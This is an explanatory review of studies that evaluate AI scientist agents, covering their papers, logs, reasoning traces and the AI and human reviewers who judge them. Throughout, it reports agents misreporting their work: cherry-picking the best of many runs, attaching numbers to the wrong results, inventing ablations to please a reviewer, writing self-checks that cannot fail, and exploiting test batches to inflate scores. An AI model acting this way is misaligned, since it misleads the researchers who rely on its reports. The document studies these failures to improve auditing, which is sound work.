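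There were exceptions. After one harsh review, the persona agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had demanded. In another test, it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. When the team later allowed an extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed. But neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first day.

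Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble prioritizing objections. The reviews listed the damaging ones among many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The AI reviewer was also too lenient, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents cited it in their final reports. The setup may have contributed too, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question.

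The team learned from the logs, and could not have learned from the manuscripts, that the agents had enough time and money for a better design. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5, and both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. In Fujimura's runs, where the agents had two hours to respond, they may still have lacked the time or money for a better design.

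Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore don't show that AI reviewers can reliably judge research.

### Interested reviewers and older models

The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Africa added a side comment, marked as unsuitable for a formal review, that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". Stephan Rabanser, an author of the PFN detector, was on the core team of the evaluation and also reviewed the agents' papers. Some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they say this could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. The AI reviewer had no rival paper, so its agreement with the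 experts on the main flaws makes bias a less likely explanation for those criticisms, though it gives less support to the exact scores.

Two papers are also a small sample, and the choice of model and software may have affected the results. A bug in OpenClaw forced 14 restarts in one run and 5 in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The team repeated the PFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a real dataset with a natural shift, which was an improvement, but it again ran experiments too small to establish much and made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

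Some outside experts blame the software around the model and think stricter guardrails would have solved part of the problem, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news report from *Nature*. Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators beforehand. Three expected that better software could prevent a failure, eight said maybe and one said no. Fujimura's agents still made errors of interpretation, even though they had newer models, a detailed procedure for choosing a question and a critic from the start. However, their questions were too different for a direct comparison to mean much.

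These seven studies also do not show that agents usually keep accurate records of what they did. *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests agents on research directions supplied by scientists, warns that a paper can seem sound even if nobody ran its experiments as described.

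## Benchmarks and deployed systems that grade honesty and science separately

The seven case studies show that an accurate record can accompany a weak conclusion, but not how often this happens. Larger collections of AI-written papers give a better idea, if someone grades each paper's honesty separately from its science. A benchmark published in October 2026 grades 135 papers this way.

### Three conditions for a follow-up paper

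For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers that nobody had yet published. The topics range from plasma physics to color perception. One follow-up requires a method for choosing measurements that reconstructs an unknown function faster than two existing methods. An agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and a specification of what the new study must do. It submits a paper, code and logs.

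A judge, which is also an AI agent, checks the submission against a list of items under three conditions:

- Integrity. The paper must describe the work honestly. Its numbers have to trace to the logs, for example, and its method has to match the code.
- Completeness. The submission must contain everything the specification lists, such as a plan written before the evaluation and a training log for each random seed.
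- Sufficiency. The work must clear the bar that the scientist set. For the measurement task, the strongest outcome is to match both older methods with at most half as many measurements on at least four of five test functions.

The first condition is a fidelity check, and the third comes closest to judging the science. The specification states all the conditions, so the agents had them in advance. The agents had no time limit, and the researchers restarted each one, up to five times, until it treated its work as complete.

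Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. The table gives the number of papers that passed every item under a condition and, in parentheses, the number that passed at least 90% of the items.

| Agent | Papers | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 15 | 11 (13) | 1 (8) | 0 (4) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 15 | 6 (9) | 0 (1) | 0 (3) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 4 (9) | 0 (4) | 0 (3) |
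| Six other agents | 90 | 0 (0) | 0 (2) | 0 (2) |
| All | 135 | 21 (31) | 1 (15) | 0 (12) |

The one complete paper was also among the 21 that passed on integrity. No paper met the scientists' bar.

### Why honest papers missed the scientists' bar

Eleven of GPT-6-Astra's 15 papers passed every integrity item and none passed every sufficiency item, but this comparison exaggerates the gap between honest reporting and good science because the lists differ in length. Based on the counts in *Beyond fabrication*, which reanalyzes the same verdicts, the judge applied about 18 integrity items to each paper and about 61 items for the other two conditions together. GPT-6-Astra passed 97.8% of integrity items. If an agent had that chance of passing each item, and the items were independent, it would pass all 18 about two times in three but all 61 only about one time in four.

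Part of the gap is real. GPT-6-Astra passed only 83.6% of the items for completeness and sufficiency, and under the 90% rule, 13 of its papers still passed on integrity, compared with 4 on sufficiency.

Some requirements had little to do with sound reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 ran one comparison method once instead of ten times, and the researchers counted this as a departure from the protocol even though the method was deterministic. GLM-5.3 reproduced an original model with an error of 0.358, just above the 0.354 the specification allowed.

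The published totals count failures for each agent, not separately for the 21 honest papers, but they do set minimums. GPT-6-Astra missed the scientific targets in 9 of its 15 papers. At most 6 of its 11 honest papers can therefore have met them, and at least 5 did not. The same arithmetic for all three agents with honest papers gives the following:

- At least 15 of the 21 honest papers had inadequate files or records.
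- At least 5 missed the scientific targets.
- At least 5 had inadequate analysis or explanation.

The true numbers may be higher, and the groups can overlap. Inadequate records are the most common fault these totals can establish, but a missing log is not a flaw in the idea or conclusion.

A missed target isn't necessarily a conceptual error either. GPT-5.6-Sol developed a new way to describe an atom's surroundings in simulations of metals. It found that its method needed more data than the target allowed and did worse than the old method on three further metals. It reported this as a limitation. That conclusion may well be correct, but the researchers object that the agent stopped there instead of trying another approach. They read the records of 64 runs and found that in 34 the agent noticed an unmet requirement and then reported it or accepted a lesser result.

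Inadequate analysis is the category most likely to contain conceptual errors. GLM-5.3 made such an error in a paper that also failed on integrity. Its task was to find where a simulation of relativistic plasma stops being valid for a fundamental reason. A quantity had the wrong sign at all three grid spacings it tried. It presented this as a fundamental limit, even though its own notes gave the finer spacing that would avoid the problem. An auditor could find the three spacings in the log, but would have to know that a fault that disappears on a finer grid comes from the numerical method, not the physics.

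In 58 of the 64 runs, the agents checked their own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its program for launching the experiments included them at only one. It then built a completion check from that program's list, so the check reported that all 41 runs had finished and could not have found the missing ones.

The benchmark also leaves out an important part of conceptual review. The scientists supplied the questions, so no agent could fail for choosing a badly posed one. They fixed many of the comparisons and measures too, but in about half of the follow-ups the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question and could get that wrong.

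### How far to trust the judge

The judge was GPT-6-Astra, so it graded its own papers. *Beyond fabrication* describes a partial check in which Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and items. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6-Astra had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest integrity faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, so favoritism probably doesn't explain GPT-6-Astra's lead. But the count of 21 honest papers could easily have been much higher with another judge.

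The scientists also read some of the papers themselves. Each original author received three papers, without knowing which agent had written each one, and the researchers split the authors' comments into separate points.

| What the scientists commented on | Points | Points where the judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 |
| Major weaknesses | 133 | 104 |
| Scientific quality and impact | 73 | 35 |

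The judge was least reliable on the points furthest from the written conditions. One scientist complained that a paper summarized earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had passed both relevant items because the paper compared its method with several others. The researchers conclude that experts should continue to make this kind of judgment.

The perfect agreement in the first row is less impressive than it looks because no paper met its scientist's standard. A judge that failed every paper would also have agreed with every complaint.

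### Real numbers under the wrong name

Most of the dishonest papers had a mismatch between text and code or a number that contradicted the record. *Beyond fabrication* checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Of these, 158 were correct and 45 were settings or other values that reported no result. The remaining 53 lacked support, but 47 of them appeared in the agent's files as values for something else.

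One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but the matching value was a standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as its own method's score. A third reported that a quantum circuit needed 1.57 times as many operations, but the only match was a log line showing that a step took 1.57 seconds.

These errors resemble failures of construct validity, but a reader can confirm them by checking the record, because the file labels 0.045 as a standard deviation. No file could show whether the word count in the study of personas measures formality. A misattributed number is therefore a fidelity error, even when correcting it would reverse the paper's conclusion about which method is better.

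*Beyond fabrication* also presents a program that searches for misattributed numbers. It looks for each number in the result files and compares the words around the number in the paper with the names in those files. It also tries slightly different values, and certifies the number only if none of them fits as well. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct. It left many correct numbers uncertified, including 19 of the 31 without certificates in a final test, so a missing certificate is poor evidence of an error. An AI verifier recognized nearly all of the correct numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones.

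The program depends on the names the agent gave its results. If an agent saved a word count as "formality" and the paper reported it as formality, the names would match and the program could certify the number.

The program also raises doubts about some of the 21 honest papers. It certified 76% of the numbers in the GPT-6-Astra papers it could process and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 14% in those by Claude Opus 5.5, four of whose papers passed on integrity. The judge had only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so it probably checked the main results but not most of the others. A hand-labeled sample of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers would show whether they are less accurate.

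### FARS's integrity audit and its ratings

Unlike the benchmark, in which scientists chose the questions and an AI graded the answers, FARS chose its own questions and people graded its papers. It started from nine broad topics in AI, ran for 417 hours, and wrote 166 papers for about $1,120 each. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. Each review included an ordinary rating and an integrity audit that checked the paper against its files.

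The scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, and 6 is the mark for acceptance. No reviewer gave an 8 or a 10.

| Rating | Reviews | Reviews reporting an integrity violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 |
| 2 | 121 | 27 |
| 4 | 88 | 9 |
| 6 | 50 | 1 |

Reviewers reported violations in 39 of the 140 papers. Only 16 papers had an average rating of 6, so at least 85 had no reported violation but still averaged below 6. Of the 47 reviews that reported a violation, 46 gave a rating below 6, so a violation was a strong sign of a weak paper. The absence of a violation was much weaker evidence of a good paper, because 186 of the other 235 reviews also gave a rating below 6.

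The written comments suggest why. Tang and colleagues had a language model sort them, and it found criticism of the experiments in 93% of the reviews, including all 50 that gave a 6. The most common complaints were that a paper used too few datasets and that its results might not generalize, each in 47% of reviews. More clearly conceptual complaints included weak theoretical justification (27%), unrealistic assumptions (22%) and overinterpreted results (18%). A low rating could also reflect a lack of novelty, so the 85 papers can't be counted as 85 conceptual errors.

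Many conceptual errors were missing from the audit's results because reviewers were instructed to report a violation only when a paper was deceptive or contradicted its own files, and to treat other faults as ordinary weaknesses. A reviewer who read the code and saw that the design was poor could therefore be correct to report no violation. Reviewers described a fault in the experimental design, such as an unfair comparison, in 64 reviews, but reported a violation in only 22 of them. By comparison, they reported a violation in 20 of the 22 reviews that described a method that did not exist or did not match the code.

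One of the better papers shows that a sound negative result could do well with reviewers. It tested whether correcting a model's bias toward certain positions in a text explains the success of a method that repeatedly sorts documents by how much attention the model pays them, and concluded that the correction was not enough. Reviewers praised the clear test and rated the paper 6, 6 and 4.

The ratings and the audits are not independent, because the same person did both. A reviewer who has just found an invented number is unlikely to rate the paper highly. The count of 16 papers at the acceptance mark is also generous, since 14 of them had only one reviewer. Among the 95 papers with two or more reviewers, only 2 averaged 6. Tang and colleagues also selected the reviewers of their own system, including two of its developers.

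### Code audits and reviews at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, had AI systems as both the main authors and the main reviewers. Three language models reviewed 253 complete submissions, human experts then reviewed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organizers accepted 48 (Bianchi, Queen et al., 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also audited the submitted code, and the audits are on the conference's website.

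Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 clearly separates honesty from science. The submission is a case study of 37 days of work between a person and an AI system. The auditor confirmed the paper's main counts exactly, including 7,271 conversational turns and 1,082,182 words, and gave it four out of five stars for research integrity. But the auditor added that the paper's core claims could not be verified from the code because they came from interpreting individual cases.

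The auditor also pointed out two conceptual problems. The paper linked improvements in reliability to changes in the rules the AI followed, but the researchers had picked five of these changes by hand, and the person using the system may have become better at it over the 37 days. The hand-picked list was in the code, but the paper had already admitted both problems, so a reader of the manuscript could have found them too.

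The other two audits mostly concern missing material. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284, a study of how AI reviewers respond to fabricated papers, rates the submission as high risk. The submission contained no experimental results and no code for calculating the reported acceptance rates, so its claims cannot be verified. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 197 describes the code as complete but notes missing experimental data and reliance on a commercial model service.

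An auditor with outdated background knowledge can mistake a correct detail for an error. This auditor treated "gpt-5" in the code of submission 284 as a critical problem because it believed no such model existed, although the conference was using GPT-5 as a reviewer. It also misdated its report on submission 157 to October 2024, even though the data it had examined came from the summer of 2025.

Some of the reviewers' objections that Bianchi and colleagues describe are similar to those in the audits. One AI reviewer noticed that a paper's text and table gave different values for the same statistic, a fidelity error that was visible in the manuscript alone. A human reviewer suspected that another paper had presented only its positive results, much as the auditor objected to the hand-picked changes. Reviewers also raised points that these three audits did not. For instance, an AI and a human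 both criticized a transport study for using a highly simplified setting, and human reviewers found some work technically correct but uncreative.

These examples come from different papers, so they can't show whether an audit and a review of the same paper would agree. Bianchi and colleagues don't mention the audits, and nobody seems to have published a comparison. One should be possible, because the conference has also released its reviews.

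### Epoch AI's test of a new training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI measured the science without relying on anyone's opinion of the models' write-ups. It asked models to invent a training method and compared their results with those of a recent human method the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated these results.

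According to the summary in *Beyond fabrication*, the agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their own records show they knew they were doing it. When Epoch AI removed the effect of this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, had found no such selective reporting in their two agents' papers.

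Selection of this kind can produce an apparent gain without any improvement. Suppose an agent trains the same model ten times and the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the ten will be about 0.8 points above the average. That score would pass a check that traces each reported number to its run, because it is real and correctly labeled. To detect the selection, the auditor has to compare it with the other nine scores.

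A reviewer with a log of every run could have corrected the inflated gains. But the log would not have shown that a method could achieve almost seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's gain. Epoch AI knew this only because people had already found such a method.

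## What records of an agent's reasoning show

Reasoning traces provide the strongest evidence that logs can reveal conceptual errors, because an agent sometimes writes down a mistake as it makes it. For example, it may note that a result contradicts its hypothesis but keep the hypothesis. The result files would show the contradiction but not that the agent had identified it. Kirgis and colleagues used logs to learn how early their agents settled on a method, and Luo and colleagues' auditor did better with logs than without, but neither team mapped the agents' reasoning step by step.

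In an April 2026 study, Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In some domains, the agents had to carry out a known procedure, such as simulating a material or operating an atomic force microscope. In others, they had to work out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution, the wiring of a resistor network or the structure of a molecule. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

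### From a trace to a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labeled the traces, in two passes. In the first, it read 20 messages at a time and marked the steps it found:

- Hypothesis: a claim the agent could still revise, such as its best guess at the answer.
- Test: any action that seeks information, including a simple lookup.
- Evidence: whatever a tool returned.
- Judgment: an interpretation that goes beyond repeating the output.
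- Commitment: sticking to an answer that the evidence does not yet fully support.

In the second pass, the model drew arrows between the steps. An arrow can mean that a test addresses a hypothesis, or that evidence informs or contradicts one. An update is an arrow from a hypothesis to its revised version. The model had to support each label and arrow with a quotation from the trace, and it was instructed not to judge whether the content was correct.

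A program can then search the graph for patterns. It counts evidence as ignored if the agent never used it later, and a hypothesis as untested if no arrow connects it to a test.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| Some evidence ignored | 68% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 53% |
| No belief ever updated | 71% |
| A belief revised after contrary evidence | 26% |
| One hypothesis checked by several independent tests | 7% |

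The rates come from a labeled sample of 626 traces rather than all 25,000 runs. Testing matters most in the domains with something hidden to find, and 63% of traces in those domains contained an untested hypothesis.

### A molecule that did not fit

In one published trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. One of these, the hydrogen NMR spectrum, has a signal for each group of equivalent hydrogen atoms, and the size of the signal shows how many atoms are in the group. The end of the trace goes as follows:

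1. Hypothesis. The agent proposes a molecule that contains an isopropyl group, which has two identical methyl groups and therefore six equivalent hydrogens.
2. Test. It simulates the spectrum this molecule would have.
3. Evidence. The simulated spectrum has a signal for six hydrogens at 1.46 on the standard scale. The measured one has a signal for only three, at 1.43.
4. Judgment. The agent writes, "So this isn't isopropyl ester."
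5. Commitment. Two messages later it submits the isopropyl ester as its final answer, with the explanation that simulations are approximate.

In the graph, an arrow marked "contradicts" leads to the hypothesis, but no arrow leads from the hypothesis to a revised one. A reader can find this error without knowing chemistry. The same pattern appeared in 23% of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% from GPT-4o and 8% from GPT-OSS-120B.

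A chemist could see that the agent's excuse doesn't work, because a simulation may put a signal in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows from the proposed structure. The agent also listed as key evidence a signal with four peaks at 5.05. Four peaks suggest a hydrogen with three neighboring hydrogens, but the corresponding hydrogen in an isopropyl group has six neighbors and should give seven peaks, so this signal counts against the agent's answer. The graph can't show this second mistake because the labeling model had to ignore the chemistry.

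### What the rates count

A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent ignored at least one piece of evidence, so the figure can be high even when agents use most of what they find. Suppose an agent makes 22 observations per run and has a 5% chance of ignoring each one. About 68% of its traces would contain ignored evidence, although it used 95% of what it found.

Every tool output also counts as evidence, including a routine listing of files. This may be why agents ignored evidence most often in the domains with a known procedure (82% of traces) and less often in those with something hidden to find (60%). It may also be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best performer of the three, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces and GPT-OSS-120B in only 35%. Claude made more tool calls, so it had more outputs to leave unused.

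The 71% figure has a similar problem, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to change it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a belief after contrary evidence in 41% of its traces, compared with 21% for GPT-4o and 13% for GPT-OSS-120B, but how often a model should have done so depends on how often it encountered contrary evidence.

An arrow can also be missing because the labeling model was instructed to leave out any it was unsure of. A related difficulty appears in one of the published examples, where an agent setting up a simulation mistook a folder for a file. Ríos-García and colleagues write that the agent never revised this belief, but a later command in the same trace uses a file inside that folder. The agent had apparently corrected its mistake without writing about it, so the execution log is better evidence of what it believed than its notes are.

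Three experts checked the model's labels on 25 traces. They agreed with the model on 95.7% of the items and with each other on 92.6%. High agreement was easy to reach because the experts accepted nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.067 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the experts seldom agreed about which items were wrong. Another correction, designed for lopsided cases like this one, gave 0.853. A bigger concern is that the experts seem to have judged the labels and arrows the model produced, while the most striking patterns depend on arrows it did not draw.

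The paper's figures also conflict in places. A passage in its appendix gives 4% and 1% as the shares of traces in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o revised beliefs after contrary evidence, but its detailed table gives 41% and 21%. The published traces leave little doubt that such errors happen, but I trust the exact rates much less.

Even a perfect graph would not show whether a conclusion is right. An agent can guess correctly without running any tests, or reason methodically about a bad question. For example, an agent could hypothesize that the toxicity program described earlier is accurate, test it against the program's own database and take the perfect score as confirmation. The graph would contain a properly connected hypothesis, test, evidence and judgment, but the test would not establish that the program is accurate.

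### Newer models and changed evidence

All three models are now well behind the best available. The agents also had simple software around them and only 20 to 40 model calls per task. Two later papers suggest that some of the same habits persist.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (July 2026) describes an agent that plans its work in advance. The agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. The paper proposes a protocol that requires an agent to link every change of belief to a specific piece of evidence. This would have made the silent correction of the folder mistake visible. But the agent would still interpret the evidence itself, so it could misread a result and record the misreading while following the protocol.

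In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (October 2026), Zhang and Li changed the evidence given to agents and checked whether their answers changed, rather than reading what the agents wrote about the evidence. They used 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells, each with a fixed set of possible answers. For one version of the data files, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, for example by deleting a gene. For another, they edited the data to support a different answer. They call a correct answer evidence-grounded if the agent also changes or qualifies it when the evidence is removed, and switches to the new answer when the evidence is reversed.

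Three Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5, answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Only 41% of their answers were both correct and grounded in evidence. GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question correctly, but only 33% of its answers were grounded in evidence.

The agents often noticed that something was missing. In one run, the agent had to choose the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, but Zhang and Li had deleted the right answer, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left". In 35% of the Claude runs with missing evidence, the agent stated that the data were not enough to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs it still gave the original answer. When the evidence contradicted the original answer, agents followed the evidence in 61% of runs. In most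 of the runs where they kept the original answer, they never mentioned a conflict.

Some of this behavior is reasonable. The format required an answer, so choosing PECAM1 by elimination was sensible. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the agents gave the original answer less than half as often. A biologist might also distrust a dataset that contradicts textbook knowledge. The 41% therefore does not measure how often the models reason well.

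Prior knowledge seems to explain much of the result. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless codes, accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data hardly changed. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The models could evidently analyze the data but had often relied on what they already knew instead. An AI scientist system could likewise run the right analysis, log it faithfully and then report what its prior knowledge suggested rather than what the analysis showed.

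### Whether the written reasoning explains the answer

An arrow from a piece of evidence to a judgment shows only that the agent wrote about the evidence, not that the evidence affected the answer. Zhang and Li prove this by showing that, for any trace and answer, one can construct two agents that produce exactly that trace on the original data, only one of which would change its answer if the data changed. As with the identical records discussed earlier, an auditor can't distinguish the two agents from the trace alone. The auditor has to run them on altered data, which requires access to the agents as well as their records.

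The proof shows that a trace can't establish for certain what determined an answer, but a trace could still be informative most of the time. Zhang and Li cite earlier warnings, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), that written reasoning need not reflect what produced an answer. Their own experiment gives some idea of how informative traces are.

Zhang and Li asked language models to judge condensed traces from the runs with reversed evidence. Judges given the benchmark's original answer key scored a run that followed the data above one that ignored it only about 12% of the time, as expected, because the key no longer matched the data. When asked to grade whether the answer was grounded in the data, the judges scored the run that followed the data higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

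Each agent also had to report whether the data supported its answer. Agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs that followed the reversed evidence, compared with 13% of those that kept the old answer. So the agents often disclosed the problem when they had to fill in a field about it, even if they didn't act on it. Such a field could help an auditor, though an agent trained to pass audits might learn to fill it in differently.

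### Papers compared with their code and results

Comparing a machine-written paper with its code and results can expose a bad interpretation, as reasoning traces can. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*. Their system starts from a published paper and its code, changes the method until it beats the original, and writes up the result. They generated 18 papers from three originals, chose a good one for each, and published the three with comments in the margins. Members of the team had written two of the originals, so they knew the field well.

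Their comments cover problems that different kinds of checking can settle:

| Problem in a generated paper | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|
| It reports averages over three random seeds, with significance tests, but the experiment ran once | The record of runs |
| It says an experiment removed a training schedule, but the experiment reversed the schedule | The code |
| It describes an analysis as part of the method, but the experiment did not use it | The code |
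| It claims to beat the original method at every setting of a parameter, without results for the original at those settings | A careful reading of the paper |
| It compares two versions of the method using a figure that contains only one of them | A careful reading of the paper |
| It does not explain how its problem differs from the usual version of the task | Knowledge of the field |

The reversed schedule is a fidelity error that undermines a conclusion. The method gives some goals more weight early in training and less later. According to the paper, removing this schedule lowered the score from 93.0 to 92.1, so the schedule was essential. But the experiment used the opposite schedule, so the drop may only mean that the opposite schedule is harmful, and constant weights might have done just as well. The code reveals the mismatch, but an auditor must still work out how it affects the conclusion.

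Other misinterpretations needed more judgment. Miyai and colleagues complain that the system writes plausible but groundless explanations of why a method works. For instance, one paper presents a method for detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. The method gains accuracy by giving more weight to the text's early words, and the paper's explanation is that early words establish the domain and style. The experiments suggest that weighting early words works better than weighting middle ones, but they don't test the explanation, and comparing the paper with the code couldn't confirm or refute it.

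The clearest example of an error that took expertise to catch came up during development. The task was to tell images of known classes from images of unknown ones. Test code in this field usually feeds the two kinds to the program in separate batches. The system wrote a method that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the whole batch. Because every batch contained only one kind of image, those statistics helped identify which kind each image was, and the test results improved. The code ran, and rerunning it would have reproduced the gain, so an auditor had to know that real images don't arrive sorted this way.

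Miyai and colleagues say that human experts recognize this mistake immediately, and they expect it to persist as coding agents improve. They don't test that prediction, and a current AI auditor might well know the convention too. A simple check is to mix the two kinds of image in each batch and see whether the gain remains, though someone has to think of running it.

The system's instructions may have caused some of the overstatement. In one prompt, the developers tell the agent that reviews a draft to make claims more compelling "instead of flagging claims as overstated", although they also ask it to report biased readings of figures. In another, they tell the writing agent not to include a section on limitations. An auditor who read only the drafts and the reviewing agent's feedback would probably blame the model for exaggerations that the developers had encouraged.

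When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. The developers made this less common by forbidding it and, above all, by giving the agent fuller summaries of the real results, but they didn't eliminate it. For one of the three originals, DeepReviewer, an AI model trained to review papers, scored some rejected drafts higher than the one the team chose, but when the team read those drafts, it found more false numbers and claims in them.

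## How well readers of the manuscript find conceptual errors

Auditors can leave conceptual errors to the manuscript's readers only if those readers find them. The evidence so far is mixed. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found the main flaws of two papers from the PDF alone. Luo and colleagues' auditor, given only the paper, gave correct verdicts 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

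In the best-known early result, The AI Scientist's paper on arithmetic expressions passed peer review at a workshop in 2025. The developers had submitted three papers, and only this one scored high enough to pass, with ratings of 6, 7 and 6. They then withdrew it, as planned. The reviewers raised conceptual objections but still gave the paper passing scores, and they could not have known from the manuscript that its training and test data overlapped.

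In the same year, Son, Hong and colleagues published SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and 6% of the faults it reported matched a known one. The errors included faulty proofs and duplicated images, so SPOT was not mainly a test of conceptual review.

Both results are now dated. Since then, AI scientist systems have written hundreds of papers, o3 has fallen several generations behind, and journals and conferences have begun to use AI reviewers routinely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 AAAI conference used them on all 22,977 main-track submissions. TMLR, a machine learning journal, announced in July 2026 that every submission would get one AI review, limited to soundness, alongside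 the human reviews.

### Forty-five scientists rate the reviews

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether reviewers' individual criticisms are right. They took 82 papers whose original reviews the publisher had released, all from *Nature* and its sister journals and 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the early version of each paper that the human reviewers had seen.

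The researchers split all the reviews into individual criticisms, and 45 scientists from the papers' own fields spent 469 hours rating 2,960 of them. The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, and for those rated above 0, they judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. They also picked the best and the worst human review of each paper.

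| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. GPT-5.2's lead over the best human in the last column is statistically significant, while the other two models don't differ significantly from the best human.

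The AI reviewers look better in that column partly because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while a human review contained about nine on average, including small points meant to help the authors. A reviewer limited to five will naturally choose the serious ones. In absolute numbers, the best human reviewers received 544 ratings that met all three conditions and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author who wanted to hear about as many real problems as possible would have done better with the human.

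Two of the scientists, both experts in the right field, independently rated the criticisms of 27 papers. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time, but on its significance only 60% of the time. Deciding how much a flaw matters is a large part of conceptual review.

The study also can't show how many errors all the reviewers missed, because there was no list of the papers' errors to check against. It does show how much reviewers differ. Only 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a match in another human's review of the same paper, and 27% had a match in a single AI review. Three AI reviewers together commented on the same part of the paper for 83% of the human criticisms, but made the same criticism for only 46%. They missed 41% of the human criticisms that met all three conditions. The humans missed problems too, since 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in the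 human reviews, and the scientists rated 82% of those correct.

A conceptual error that one reader overlooks may therefore be obvious to another, which is a good reason to have several readers. Adding more AI reviewers helps less because they repeat each other. Kim and colleagues compared every criticism in one review with every criticism in another, and found that 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, against 3% of the pairs from two humans. Short lists of major faults would overlap more in any case, but after adjusting for length, an AI reviewer's criticism still had roughly three times as many matches in another AI review as a human's had in another human review.

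### Technical and conceptual criticisms

Kim and colleagues did not rate technical and conceptual criticisms separately, but the scientists' written comments can be used to divide them roughly. The scientists left 132 comments about strengths of the AI reviewers and 260 about weaknesses. The table lists the largest groups of comments about the content of the criticisms, and its last column shows the kind of checking closest to each group.

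| What the scientists commented on | Comments | Nearest kind of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: caught faults in statistics or method | 45 | Conceptual review of the design |
| Strength: read the code | 28 | Fidelity check |
| Strength: knew what a technical term or method commits a paper to | 27 | Conceptual review of the claims |
| Strength: noticed that sections disagreed | 15 | Fidelity check |
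| Weakness: ignored what is normal in the field | 54 | Conceptual review |
| Weakness: was too harsh or asked for work outside the paper's scope | 46 | Conceptual review |
| Weakness: called something missing that was in the paper | 37 | Careful reading |

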